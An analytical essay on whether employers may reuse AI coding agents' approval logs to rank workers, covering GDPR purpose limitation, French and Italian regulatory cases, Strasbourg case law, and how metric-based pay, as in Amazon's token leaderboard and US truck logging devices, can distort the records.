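The list isn't exhaustive, and the GDPR gives the factors no weights. The EU Court of Justice explained what the factors are for in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company that had copied subscribers' data into a separate database to run tests and fix errors. They test whether there is a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the purposes, and whether the new use departs from what subscribers could legitimately expect. The court found such a link between providing the service and fixing errors that might disrupt it. But Digi then kept the copy for about a year and a half, and the court held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than the tests require. An employer that copies its security log into a separate database to compute figures would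 likewise have to justify both the copying and how long it keeps the copy.

### Cost per team and a ranking for pay

A company might keep an agent log to detect attacks and investigate incidents, and tell its engineers that the log is for those purposes. Its finance department might later want to use the log to calculate each team's monthly cost. A department head might want to use it to rank engineers by refusal rate, response time and lines of code, and to base bonuses on the ranking.

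Neither request has much to do with catching attackers. The cost total is somewhat relevant, since a stolen account or an agent stuck in a loop can cause unusual spending. The department head could argue that careless approvals are also a security problem, which might justify examining dangerous commands that someone approved within a second, but not comparing everyone's averages to decide a bonus.

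The *context* is employment, where people can't easily refuse to be logged. Engineers would probably expect their company to add up a bill it has to pay, but they would have good reason to be surprised if the time they took to answer an agent affected their pay.

As for the *nature* of the data, both uses can rely on metadata, which seldom reveal anything as sensitive as an illness. But the cost total needs only each call's team and price, while the ranking needs a detailed record of how each person behaved through the day. If the log also includes prompt text, an engineer's request for help with a letter about her sick leave would come under the GDPR's stricter rules on health data.

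The two uses differ most in their consequences. An expensive team may get a smaller budget or a cheaper model, but an engineer near the bottom of the ranking may lose part of her income. Errors also do more harm in a ranking. Claude Code labelled some technical failures as rejections by the user, which did not affect a team's costs but could have moved one engineer down several places.

*Safeguards* are also easier to find for the cost total. The security team can remove names before finance sees the data, although the total for a one-person team would still identify that person. A ranking used to set pay needs names. The employer could reduce the harm by letting engineers see and correct their figures, but the use would be just as surprising.

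On these factors, the cost total would probably pass the compatibility test, but the ranking would probably fail. The employer couldn't justify the ranking with good business reasons, because an incompatible use requires consent or a specific law. Workers' consent means little when the employer controls their pay, so in practice the employer would have to announce the new purpose and use only data it collects from then on.

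Like all processing, a compatible use needs a *legal basis*, one of the six grounds in Article 6(1). The usual one here is *legitimate interest*, which requires that the employer has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for it, and workers' interests don't outweigh it. A recital in the GDPR suggests that a compatible new use can rest on the original basis, but a careful employer would still write down its reasons. The employer must also tell workers about the new purpose before the new use starts.

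If a use is likely to create a high risk for people, the employer must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. In March 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued a recommendation on servers that filter and log employees' web browsing. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the recommendation requires an assessment if at least two of four criteria apply: sensitive or highly personal data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people, and systematic monitoring. European regulators generally treat employees as vulnerable because they depend on their employer. By that test, an agent log that covers a whole workforce would probably need an assessment even if the employer used it only for security.

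| Condition | Monthly cost per team | Ranking of individuals for pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with a security purpose | Probably | Probably not |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interest in controlling spending | Legitimate interest, if the employer can show that the ranking is necessary and fair to workers |
| Notice | Before finance first uses the log | Before the employer collects any data for the ranking |
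| Impact assessment | A short addition to the one for the log | A full one, covering errors and the effect on pay |

In the same recommendation, the CNIL rejected the idea that the GDPR's general duty to keep data secure obliges employers to install such a server, so employers have to rely on legitimate interest. If this also holds for an agent's log, even keeping the log for its original purpose, security, depends on a balance between the employer's interests and the workers', and each further use can upset that balance.

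If software set bonuses from the ranking without any real human decision, Article 22 would also apply. It generally protects people from fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* reports a sanction of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions.

### The French recommendation on logging

The CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) gives the most detailed official advice on security logs. It covers logs of what authorised users do in systems holding personal data. Logs from an agent that customer service staff use to look up accounts fit this description well. Logs from a coding agent that only runs tests fit it less neatly, though the CNIL's reasoning about staff still applies.

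The CNIL recognises that such logs protect the people whose data are in the system but can reveal how employees behave at work. It therefore wants companies to record no more about employees than the sensitivity of the data justifies. Each entry should identify the user, the time, the kind of operation and the data concerned, without copying the data themselves. Claude Code's default settings come close to this. Microsoft's incident agent is further from it because it logs arguments and outputs by default.

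The CNIL warns that any reuse for a purpose other than security is liable to be a *détournement de finalité*, a diversion of purpose. Diverting personal data from their purpose is a crime in France, punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. "Liable to be" leaves room for exceptions, so a company could still argue that calculating a cost total for a whole team is compatible with the original purpose, though the regulator's presumption would be against it.

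To reduce the risk of diversion, the CNIL suggests that everyone with access accept a charter of permitted uses, and that an alert go off if an authorised account opens the log in a way that allows changes. It also recommends storing the log apart from the main system, for example on separate equipment where applications can add entries but not overwrite them. Companies should give access only to people who strictly need it, and should timestamp and digitally sign entries at creation so that anyone who checks the signature later can detect a change. Elastic's log on Apple computers has no such protection until it reaches the central store.

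The usual retention period for logs is six months to a year. The CNIL considers this long enough to discover most security breaches, and warns that keeping more data for longer would attract attackers and people who want to use it for other purposes. A company can keep logs for longer, typically up to three years, if it needs them for internal control. The CNIL uses this term to mean checking whether staff have misused other people's data, not measuring how fast they work. The company must show that misuse would put those people at particular risk, and must have documented procedures for investigating it.

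The AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is also six months. Once that duty applies, a company can follow both by keeping its logs for between six months and a year. The Act sets no upper limit, but it defers to data protection law, which forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires. The Act's logging duty doesn't cover ordinary coding agents, so it sets no minimum for their logs.

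A long retention period for the log doesn't justify keeping everything in it for as long. Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* advises deleting the data that agents work with as soon as the task is done or, if the company must keep them longer, setting a clear period, often about 30 days. If an agent's log contains copies of customer records, those copies can remain for months after the originals are deleted. To prevent this, the CNIL recommends keeping only coded identifiers in the log when the main system deletes its data within six months.

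None of this advice binds companies, and the CNIL describes its recommendation as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. But the GDPR requires a company to be able to prove that it complies, so one that ignored the advice would have to explain why its own arrangements were good enough.

### A closed list for police logs

EU law is stricter about logs kept by the police. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police forces and other criminal justice authorities to log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in their automated systems. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible.

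Authorities may use these logs only to check that the processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data intact and secure, and in criminal proceedings. No compatibility test allows a police chief to add another purpose. An officer who looked up a former partner could face internal discipline, because a recital in the directive counts disciplinary proceedings as self-monitoring. But a chief who wanted to use the logs to promote the officers with the most searches per shift would struggle to justify that under any of the permitted uses.

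People who want to confine agent logs to oversight propose something close to this, including the exception for deliberate misuse. The list doesn't bind private employers, and "self-monitoring" is vague enough to dispute. Still, it shows that lawmakers can settle the permitted uses of a log in advance instead of weighing each new use.

### Amazon's scanners and the limits of a fine

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record the items they handle and how long their tasks take. *Watching the clock* (Blake, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon turned these records into indicators of each person's quality, productivity and inactivity, and used them in coaching and performance reviews. One or two quality errors in a week could lead to a warning letter, and in some jobs a single day of poor figures could lead to coaching. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data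 protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million.

The CNIL found that Amazon had no legal basis for three of the indicators:

- The "stow machine gun" indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

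The CNIL considered that workers had to be ready to justify every pause, even though Amazon already had many other figures for managing quality and safety. It also objected to Amazon keeping all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days.

On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reversed the findings on all three indicators. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court reasoned that the 1.25-second alert was meant to catch handling errors and didn't require anyone to work at a certain speed. The idle-time indicator ignored short pauses, and the latency indicator covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. The court accepted that these measures served Amazon's legitimate interests without intruding too far on its workers.

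The court upheld the finding on retention, however. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on national court decisions of interest to the EU, Amazon had kept the indicators indiscriminately for 31 days for various purposes, including reassigning workers, advising them, planning, and evaluating performance. Amazon couldn't show why it needed each indicator for that long. The court cut the fine to €15 million, an amount that also reflected violations Amazon hadn't contested, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly.

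An employer could use this ruling to defend a narrow indicator drawn from an agent's log. An alert for destructive commands that someone approved within a second would work like the 1.25-second alert, because it would point to a possible mistake without telling engineers how fast to answer. The ruling gives less support to a general ranking, and even less to one based on old data. A company that may keep events for six months to investigate incidents can't assume that it may use them in appraisals for that long. Amazon had used its scanner data to manage workers all along, so the case doesn't settle whether an employer may turn a security log into a rating.

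### Smaller employers and browsing logs

The CNIL, however, rejected much broader monitoring by a French property company. Arthur Cox (2025), a law firm, explains that from September 2021 to October 2022 the company used software on some employees' computers to detect periods without mouse or keyboard activity. Employees who couldn't justify such a period or make up the time could lose pay. The software also measured time spent on particular websites and programs, and took regular screenshots. The CNIL held that this intruded too far on employees' rights for legitimate interest to justify it. It fined the company €40,000 for this and for a system that continuously filmed staff and recorded their voices. The amount reflected the company's small size.

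The company in this case had also done no impact assessment, and several people viewed the results through one shared administrator login, so nobody could trace who had looked at an employee's data. Both failings are easy to repeat with an agent's log. If managers searched the log through a shared account, the company could not trace which of them had looked at an engineer's data, even if the log recorded the engineers' activity in detail.

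An Italian case comes closer to secondary use. The city of Bolzano had filtered and logged its employees' web browsing for about ten years for network security, and kept the data for a month. One employee learned the extent of the monitoring when the city accused him of spending more than 40 minutes on Facebook and over three hours on YouTube. The city later dropped the disciplinary case because the browsing data, though good enough for filtering out dangerous websites, were too unreliable to show how he had spent his day. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the city €84,000. The city had an agreement with the unions, but the authority held that it still had to comply with data protection principles.

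In 2025 the authority fined the region of Lombardy €50,000 for keeping employees' email metadata for 90 days without first completing the required procedure with the unions, and their web browsing logs for 12 months. Twelve months is within the CNIL's range for security logs, so a company that operates in France and Italy can't safely apply one retention period in both. Both Italian cases concern public employers and comparable records, but the authority's reasoning doesn't depend on either fact.

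### The Strasbourg court's test

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. The court's leading case on workplace monitoring is *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded about a week of his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and then dismissed him for private use of company equipment.

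The court found, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. The company had forbidden private use, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages. The judges set out six questions for national courts:

- Did the employer clearly tell the worker in advance that it might monitor communications, and how?
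- How far did the monitoring go, including whether it covered only the flow of messages or also their content?
- What legitimate reasons did the employer have?
- Could it have reached its aim less intrusively?
- What were the consequences for the worker, and how did the employer use the results?
- Did the worker have adequate safeguards, particularly against an employer reading content without prior warning?

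A team's cost total does well on this test because it needs no content and has little effect on any individual. A pay ranking based on metadata also needs no content, but it does badly because of its consequences for individuals. Summaries of employees' conversations with an AI system, like those in Anthropic's smart reports, need the strongest reasons and the clearest warning because they depend on what people wrote.

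The court applied these ideas to costs in *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v Portugal* (2022). A pharmaceutical company had dismissed a sales representative after GPS data from his company car showed that he had overstated his business mileage. A Portuguese appeal court disregarded the GPS data on his working hours but accepted the data on distance. The Strasbourg court found no violation, by four votes to three, partly because the appeal court had limited the intrusion to what the company needed to control its spending. Judges can therefore accept a cost check and reject a performance check based on the same device. But a cost check can still end in dismissal, so an employer can't call it harmless merely because its purpose is financial.

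### Can an employer declare every purpose at the start?

Employers have a good reply to the purpose limitation argument. A company can state in its first notice to staff that it keeps the log for security, cost control and performance management. If it later uses the log to rank engineers, it hasn't changed the purpose, so the compatibility test doesn't apply. Amazon's case gives this reply some support, since the Conseil d'État didn't treat evaluating workers as an improper purpose.

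The declaration has to be specific, though. An engineer who reads that the log will be used "to improve the business" would learn almost nothing about her bonus. The declaration also covers only entries collected after the notice, so the company can't use earlier ones to rank people.

Processing data for a specific purpose must also satisfy the other principles of the GDPR. Under *data minimisation*, the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, and the employer has to apply this to each purpose separately. To control costs, a company needs the price of model calls but not approval times, and finance usually doesn't need the names of people with ordinary bills. To cap individual spending, a company needs only names and amounts.

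Performance management is a legitimate aim, but approval data may not be *adequate* for it. If a refusal rate can't distinguish careful engineers from obstructive ones, it doesn't serve that aim, so using it to set pay isn't necessary. Recording the wording of every command would make the rate more informative but the monitoring more intrusive. The employer could instead have a senior colleague review a sample of the engineer's finished work, which would be less intrusive and reveal more about the work's quality.

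Proportionality depends on how the employer designs the measure. Continuously scoring every approval and letting the scores affect pay resembles the property company's software. An employer that checks only destructive commands, discusses the results with the engineer before acting on them, and deletes them after a few days is closer to what the Conseil d'État accepted. Between these two, an employer can't be sure in advance how much it may measure, because in Amazon's case the regulator and the court reached opposite conclusions about the same three indicators. In countries such as Germany, the employer may also need the works council's agreement.

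An employer that declares every purpose at the start therefore satisfies purpose limitation, but it must still meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality. Declaring every purpose also has a drawback for the company, which must tell engineers from the first day that the security log can affect their pay.

### Would the proposed GDPR amendments change this?

The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, in the same simplification package as the changes to the AI Act (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The amendments are not yet law. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February.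 The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

The Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's rule on purpose limitation. The GDPR already treats further use for research or statistics as "not incompatible" with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The Commission's version, which Compliance & Risks prints beside the current one, would make such use compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), also dropped the compatibility check but still required appropriate safeguards.

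This could make it easier to study overload in agent logs, as researchers have done with hospital logs. An employer might also try to present a team's cost total as a statistic. A pay ranking wouldn't qualify, because the GDPR's recitals describe statistical results as aggregate data not used for decisions about a particular person.

The most disputed change is a new Article 88bis, which would confirm that a company can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system. Cornelißen points out in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. However, the campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties.

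Even on noyb's reading, the article would help some uses of an agent's log more than others. It would most help a developer that wanted to train a model on the logs. It might also cover smart reports, since Claude produces them by reading transcripts. But a manager who ranks engineers in a spreadsheet is neither developing nor operating an AI system. The article concerns the legal basis, so on Cornelißen's narrower reading an employer would still have to pass the separate purpose limitation test.

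The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that the member states kept the existing definition. They proposed instead that coded data should not count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the people behind the codes. An employer would still be bound by the GDPR, because it can identify its engineers from the staff directory. The proposal could help a software vendor that receives coded logs for its own research, unless the vendor passes them to someone who can identify the engineers.

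One change could make all these rules harder for workers to enforce. Cornelißen reports that companies would find it easier to refuse data access requests they consider unfounded or excessive, though how much easier is unclear. An engineer who suspects that her approvals affected her bonus would normally start by requesting access to her personal data.

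## Does judging workers by the log corrupt it?

An engineer who suspects that her approvals affect her bonus can change how she handles the agent's requests. She can refuse less often if her manager holds refusals against her, or answer faster if he ranks engineers by how long their agents wait. Her approval record would then look better, but it would be weaker evidence that she had checked the agent's actions.

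No published study seems to have compared approval records for AI agents before and after an employer began rating people on them. The available evidence is economic theory, a survey of people who work with algorithmic systems, news reports about token counts at Amazon and Meta, and research on truck drivers. Only the token counts come from the use of AI tools such as agents, and they measure how much people use the tools, not how they oversee them.

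### Why effort moves to what the employer measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer rewards a part it can measure, the worker has a reason to move time to it from the unmeasured parts, even if those matter more. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the test doesn't cover.

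In a simple version of the model, a worker spends *m* hours on the measured part of her job and *u* hours on the unmeasured part. She earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of *b* for each hour of *m*. An hour of either is equally tiring, so moving an hour from *u* to *m* earns her *b* without tiring her more. However small the bonus, she does best by spending all her time on the measured part. Without a bonus, she has no reason to prefer either part and will divide her time as the employer asks. An employer that needs both parts should therefore pay no bonus, even if it can measure *m* perfectly.

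This version assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't care about the unmeasured part. Most engineers do care whether an agent deletes customers' data, so a small bonus would shift only some of their attention to the measured work. Holmström and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete for the same time.

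They also suggested giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A company could reward the engineers who direct agents for what they deliver, and ask a colleague whose pay doesn't depend on speed to approve dangerous commands. This would keep the engineers' incentives from affecting the approvals, but it would take up some of the colleague's time.

### An invented reviewer

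In this invented example, a reviewer receives 120 approval requests from agents in one day. Five of the proposed actions are bad, such as deleting a table that customers need. She spends 30 seconds on each request, or an hour in total, and at that pace she catches three of the five bad actions.

Her manager then starts ranking reviewers by response time. She cuts her time to 5 seconds per request and finishes in ten minutes, but now catches only one of the five bad actions (20%). If she refuses only the bad actions she notices, the two days compare as follows.

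| | 30 seconds per request | 5 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reviewed actions in the log | 120 | 120 |
| Refusals in the log | 3 | 1 |
| Bad actions that run | 2 | 4 |

The log shows 120 reviewed actions on both days, and every entry is true. It also shows fewer refusals on the second day, but the manager could take this to mean the agent had improved. He can't see how many bad actions ran, because nobody has identified them yet.

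The reviewer has saved 50 minutes but let two more bad actions through, a saving of 25 minutes for each one. If fixing a bad action takes longer than that on average, the company loses time overall. The saving appears in the log the same day, but the damage may appear weeks later, as a customer complaint that nobody connects with the ranking.

An investigator could still notice the 5-second answers, so the log keeps some of its value. It would lose that value too if the manager responded by rewarding longer response times, because the reviewer could leave each request open for 30 seconds while she read her email and approve it after a glance. Her record would look like a careful reviewer's, but she would still catch only one bad action in five.

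The company could instead measure care by planting harmless test actions that look dangerous and counting how many a reviewer refuses. This is a good solution in principle, but it is unreliable when there are few tests. With five planted actions a day, a hasty reviewer who catches 20% would match or beat a careful one who catches 60% on about one day in seven, just by luck. Over 20 working days, with 100 planted actions, luck would hardly matter. But the tests take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who learn to recognise the planted actions may catch those and still miss dangerous ones.

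### How recording changes the work

Recording can change work even before an employer attaches a reward to it. The computing scholar Philip Agre described this in 1993 as *capture*, the reorganisation of work so that computers can track it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, apply the idea to records that organisations keep so that someone can hold them to account for their algorithms. They set out Agre's five phases, which would apply to a coding agent's approvals roughly like this:

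- **Analysis:** the designers break supervision into units, such as a request and a decision.
- **Articulation:** they decide how the units fit together, for example that a command can't run before a decision.
- **Imposition:** engineers have to work this way, because the program stops until they answer.
- **Instrumentation:** the software records each decision, and engineers begin to take the recording into account.
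- **Elaboration:** the company stores and analyses the decisions, and combines them with other records such as the staff directory.

Log entries can leave out much of what an engineer did. An engineer who consults two colleagues about a command and then allows it with serious doubts produces the same "accept" as one who clicks without reading. If the company later measures supervision by counting accepts, engineers have little reason to keep consulting colleagues, because the log doesn't record those conversations.

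Chappidi and colleagues use office attendance to show how such a measure can develop. When employers counted how often people tapped their entry cards, some employees tapped in, stayed briefly and left, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by counting a visit only if it lasted at least two hours. To enforce a rule like that, an employer has to record when people leave as well as when they arrive. An employer trying to prevent hasty approvals could likewise end up recording where engineers look on the screen.

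### A survey of 100 practitioners

To see how record-keeping affects organisations, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They recruited the participants by screening 400 people with software development experience on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Those surveyed came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less in their role.

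In the survey, 74% of respondents said that their organisation used its system records to monitor or improve the system itself, which was the most common purpose, and 47% said that it used them to monitor or improve staff performance. The survey doesn't establish which purpose came first.

Twenty-three participants said that employees had tried to evade or resist the record-keeping. One described people who made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit, so the auditors would have examined a false record. Only 18% of participants agreed that the potential reuse of data was a concern for their record-keeping.

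A company can make this kind of tampering much harder by immediately sending an agent's log entries to a store that nobody can overwrite, as the CNIL recommends. But secure storage wouldn't help with the hasty reviewer, because she changes her behaviour before the software creates the entry.

Of the 58 survey participants who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance, efficiency and employee well-being. One said that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant, and another said that colleagues took more care over customers' details. Others described colleagues as depressed or less active, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

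These are participants' own reports, and people who dodge a record may not tell a colleague or a researcher. Evasion is also a broad category. One participant attributed it to employees who lacked the skills to use the technology, which is a different problem from falsifying data to meet a target. The survey covers algorithmic systems in general, including those for hiring and logistics, so it can't show how often people manipulate the logs of AI agents. Chappidi and colleagues also don't report whether evasion was more common where employers used the records to monitor staff, a comparison that would have directly tested whether judging people by a record makes it less accurate.

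### Amazon's token leaderboard

Amazon is a closer example, because its figures came from employees' use of AI. The company aimed to have over 80% of its developers use AI each week, and in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were raising their totals by running needless tasks with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents. These agents can sort email, send messages and start the release of new code.

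Amazon had told employees that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, but several of them believed that managers were watching the figures. Amazon had also stopped showing the statistics to whole teams, but managers could still see them. A person familiar with the matter said the company discouraged managers from judging performance by token use.

Some employees had reason to doubt that the figures were harmless. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that several admitted inflating their use. One did so after hearing from management that they weren't using AI enough. An employer's formal promise about appraisals therefore may not stop people from adjusting their figures if the manager who writes the appraisal sees and comments on them.

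The ranking that Amazon shut down was called KiroRank, after Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employees built it and that Amazon told Fortune it was a beta version that only some staff used. Even so, *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (Tech Newsday, 2026) describes a leaderboard that came with internal badges. A badge can give people a reason to raise their score even if the ranking doesn't officially affect their pay.

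Amazon announced internally that it was closing the leaderboard because it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell gave staff a different reason, saying that people had built it with "good intentions" but that it had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

Published accounts disagree about the dates. *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Amazon set the target in May, then ranked its developers and scrapped the scheme within the month. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), published later by the same outlet, places the ranking in June. But the Financial Times reported the needless tasks on 12 May, when the target already existed, and wrote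 that the tracking had begun "earlier this year".

Lichtenberg dates the shutdown to 29 May. A news aggregator, ScienceToStartup's *Amazon has shut down an internal leaderboard* (2026), lists the Financial Times report on it under 28 May. The tracking therefore probably began before May, and Amazon closed KiroRank in the last days of that month. Some of the later coverage appeared in June.

### Accurate entries, misleading totals

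None of these accounts suggests that anyone falsified a token count. The agents used the tokens and Amazon paid for the computing, so a finance department could have used the counts to divide the bill among teams correctly. But even complete and accurate counts would have misled a manager who wanted to know how much AI a developer's ordinary work required. They weren't representative of that work because they included tasks that existed only to raise the total.

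Token counts are usage data, so this case doesn't show that a safety audit failed. No report describes Amazon employees approving dangerous actions to improve their rank, or an investigator reaching a false conclusion because of the leaderboard.

Needless tasks could still make oversight harder, because every extra agent run produces more events for a security team to examine. Elastic advises teams to learn the normal rate of activity, but a team that did so during those months would have learned an inflated one. The extra runs also create some risk, because MeshClaw's agents act with a user's permission. Several employees told the Financial Times they feared such an agent might make errors or do something its user hadn't intended.

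Amazon's replacement measure, "normalised deployments", tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to what the company wants, and giving AI pointless tasks would no longer improve an engineer's figure much. But she could still improve it by using AI for code that she could write faster herself, and someone has to decide which code is useful.

### Amazon's October memo

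On 27 October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The memo calls older measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", and warns that treating them as targets could increase costs and make software needlessly complex. It still supports using them with care when engineers think about their careers and their organisation's performance.

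The memo's main argument for keeping the measures is that they correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. That may be true even though some people gamed them. If productive teams use AI heavily and only a few people waste tokens, high use will still go with high output on average. But a correlation found among people who are simply doing their work may not hold once they try to raise the number. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

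*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo advises managers to look at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use. It says they should find out why the lightest users don't use AI more and whether the heaviest users produce correspondingly more. Managers who follow this advice use the figures to decide what to ask rather than how to rate workers, and they may discover the waste when they ask about heavy use.

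But an engineer near the bottom can avoid an awkward conversation by running a few extra tasks. Amazon tries to prevent this by telling engineers that work that doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", and to document why. Whether they believe this will depend partly on what happens to the first people who report such work. Tilo points out that the memo leaves open whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

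A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token consumption, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Workers used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The dashboard came down after the news site The Information reported on it.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending on tokens by saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on them and had become five to ten times more productive. If he is right, strictly limiting that engineer's tokens would have been a costly mistake. But because Bosworth chose his best engineer, the example is weak evidence of whether a colleague who doubled her token count would get more done.

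### Electronic logs in trucks

Truck drivers provide better evidence of what people do when a record becomes harder to evade. US law limits their working hours because tired drivers cause accidents. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify than electronic records. From 18 December 2017, the government required nearly all large trucks to have an electronic logging device. The Department of Transportation had predicted that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

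Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this prediction with data from about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded truck crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers compared changes at smaller companies with changes at eight of these large ones, which helps separate the rule's effect from industry-wide changes such as a rise in freight.

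The rule achieved its immediate aim. Companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on working hours. But they also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall relative to those among large ones, and may have increased.

The researchers had earlier published simpler counts in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which show the scale of the changes.

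| Measure | Independent drivers who own their truck | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found a deliberate hours violation | Fell from 10.6% to 6.0% | Very few before the rule, little change |
| Unsafe driving violations | Rose from 248 to 356 a week (43%) | Rose by 6.5% |
| Accidents | Rose by 11.6% | Fell slightly, possibly by chance |

The table shows a larger increase in unsafe driving than the 2021 study does because it compares the periods before and after the rule without the study's adjustments.

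Pay is a likely explanation. Most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, so a strict limit on hours reduces their income unless they drive faster. The new device made it harder to break the hours limit, and some drivers appear to have responded by breaking rules it didn't monitor. Criminologists call this *offence displacement*. It could have made the roads more dangerous overall, because research links fatal truck crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

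The finding about accidents is less certain than the one about hours. The data end less than nine months after the rule took effect, and the researchers invited others to repeat the analysis. The inspection data also include only the unsafe driving that officers notice.

### What trucks can show about agents

The record of working hours probably became more accurate, since drivers could no longer falsify it so easily. But safety could suffer without anyone corrupting the log. Likewise, a company's agent log could record every approval exactly while the engineers pay less attention to what they approve.

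The comparison is limited because a regulator imposed the devices to enforce a safety rule, so checking drivers' hours was the primary use of the record. Employers' additional monitoring was a secondary use. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the mandate as the backbone of corporate surveillance in trucking, because companies that had to buy the devices could also use them to watch their drivers. Scott and colleagues measured the effect of the mandate, not of this additional monitoring.

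Even so, the drivers' situation is similar to that of an engineer with a deadline. If her company requires a person to approve certain commands and also rewards her for finishing tasks quickly, she can't skip the approvals, but she can read less of each command or save a rule that tells the agent not to ask again. If the company checked only that every command had an "accept", it would conclude that she had complied fully.

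### Which entries are most at risk

An entry is more vulnerable if the worker can easily change it and believes that someone with power over her pay will see it. Several parts of an agent's log are vulnerable by that standard.

| What the employer judges | How a worker could improve her figure | What the company would lose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Run needless tasks | A guide to how much AI ordinary work requires | Employees' accounts from Amazon |
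| Response time | Approve without reading | Evidence that someone considered the action | Theory, and a parallel with trucks |
| Refusals | Approve doubtful actions, or save a rule that avoids the question | Evidence that a person would stop the agent | Theory, and a parallel with trucks |
| Errors found after an incident | Report less and explain less | The reasons for a mistake | Aviation regulators' experience with safety reports |

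The evidence is strongest for token counts, where a false impression does the least direct harm to oversight, and weaker for approvals, where the harm could be much greater. There is good reason to expect the effect in approvals too, because approving a command takes one click and the log doesn't directly measure how carefully someone read it. But how much less attention engineers would pay is unknown. They may care enough about their systems to resist the pressure, or they may already approve so quickly that a ranking makes little difference.

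The effect also depends on how the figures are used. Engineers have little reason to change their approvals if the log is used only for a monthly team total, but a strong reason if it is used to rank them individually and the ranking affects their pay. If managers can see individual figures but promise not to use them, the incentive falls between these two, though Amazon's experience suggests that some people will still behave as if the figures count.

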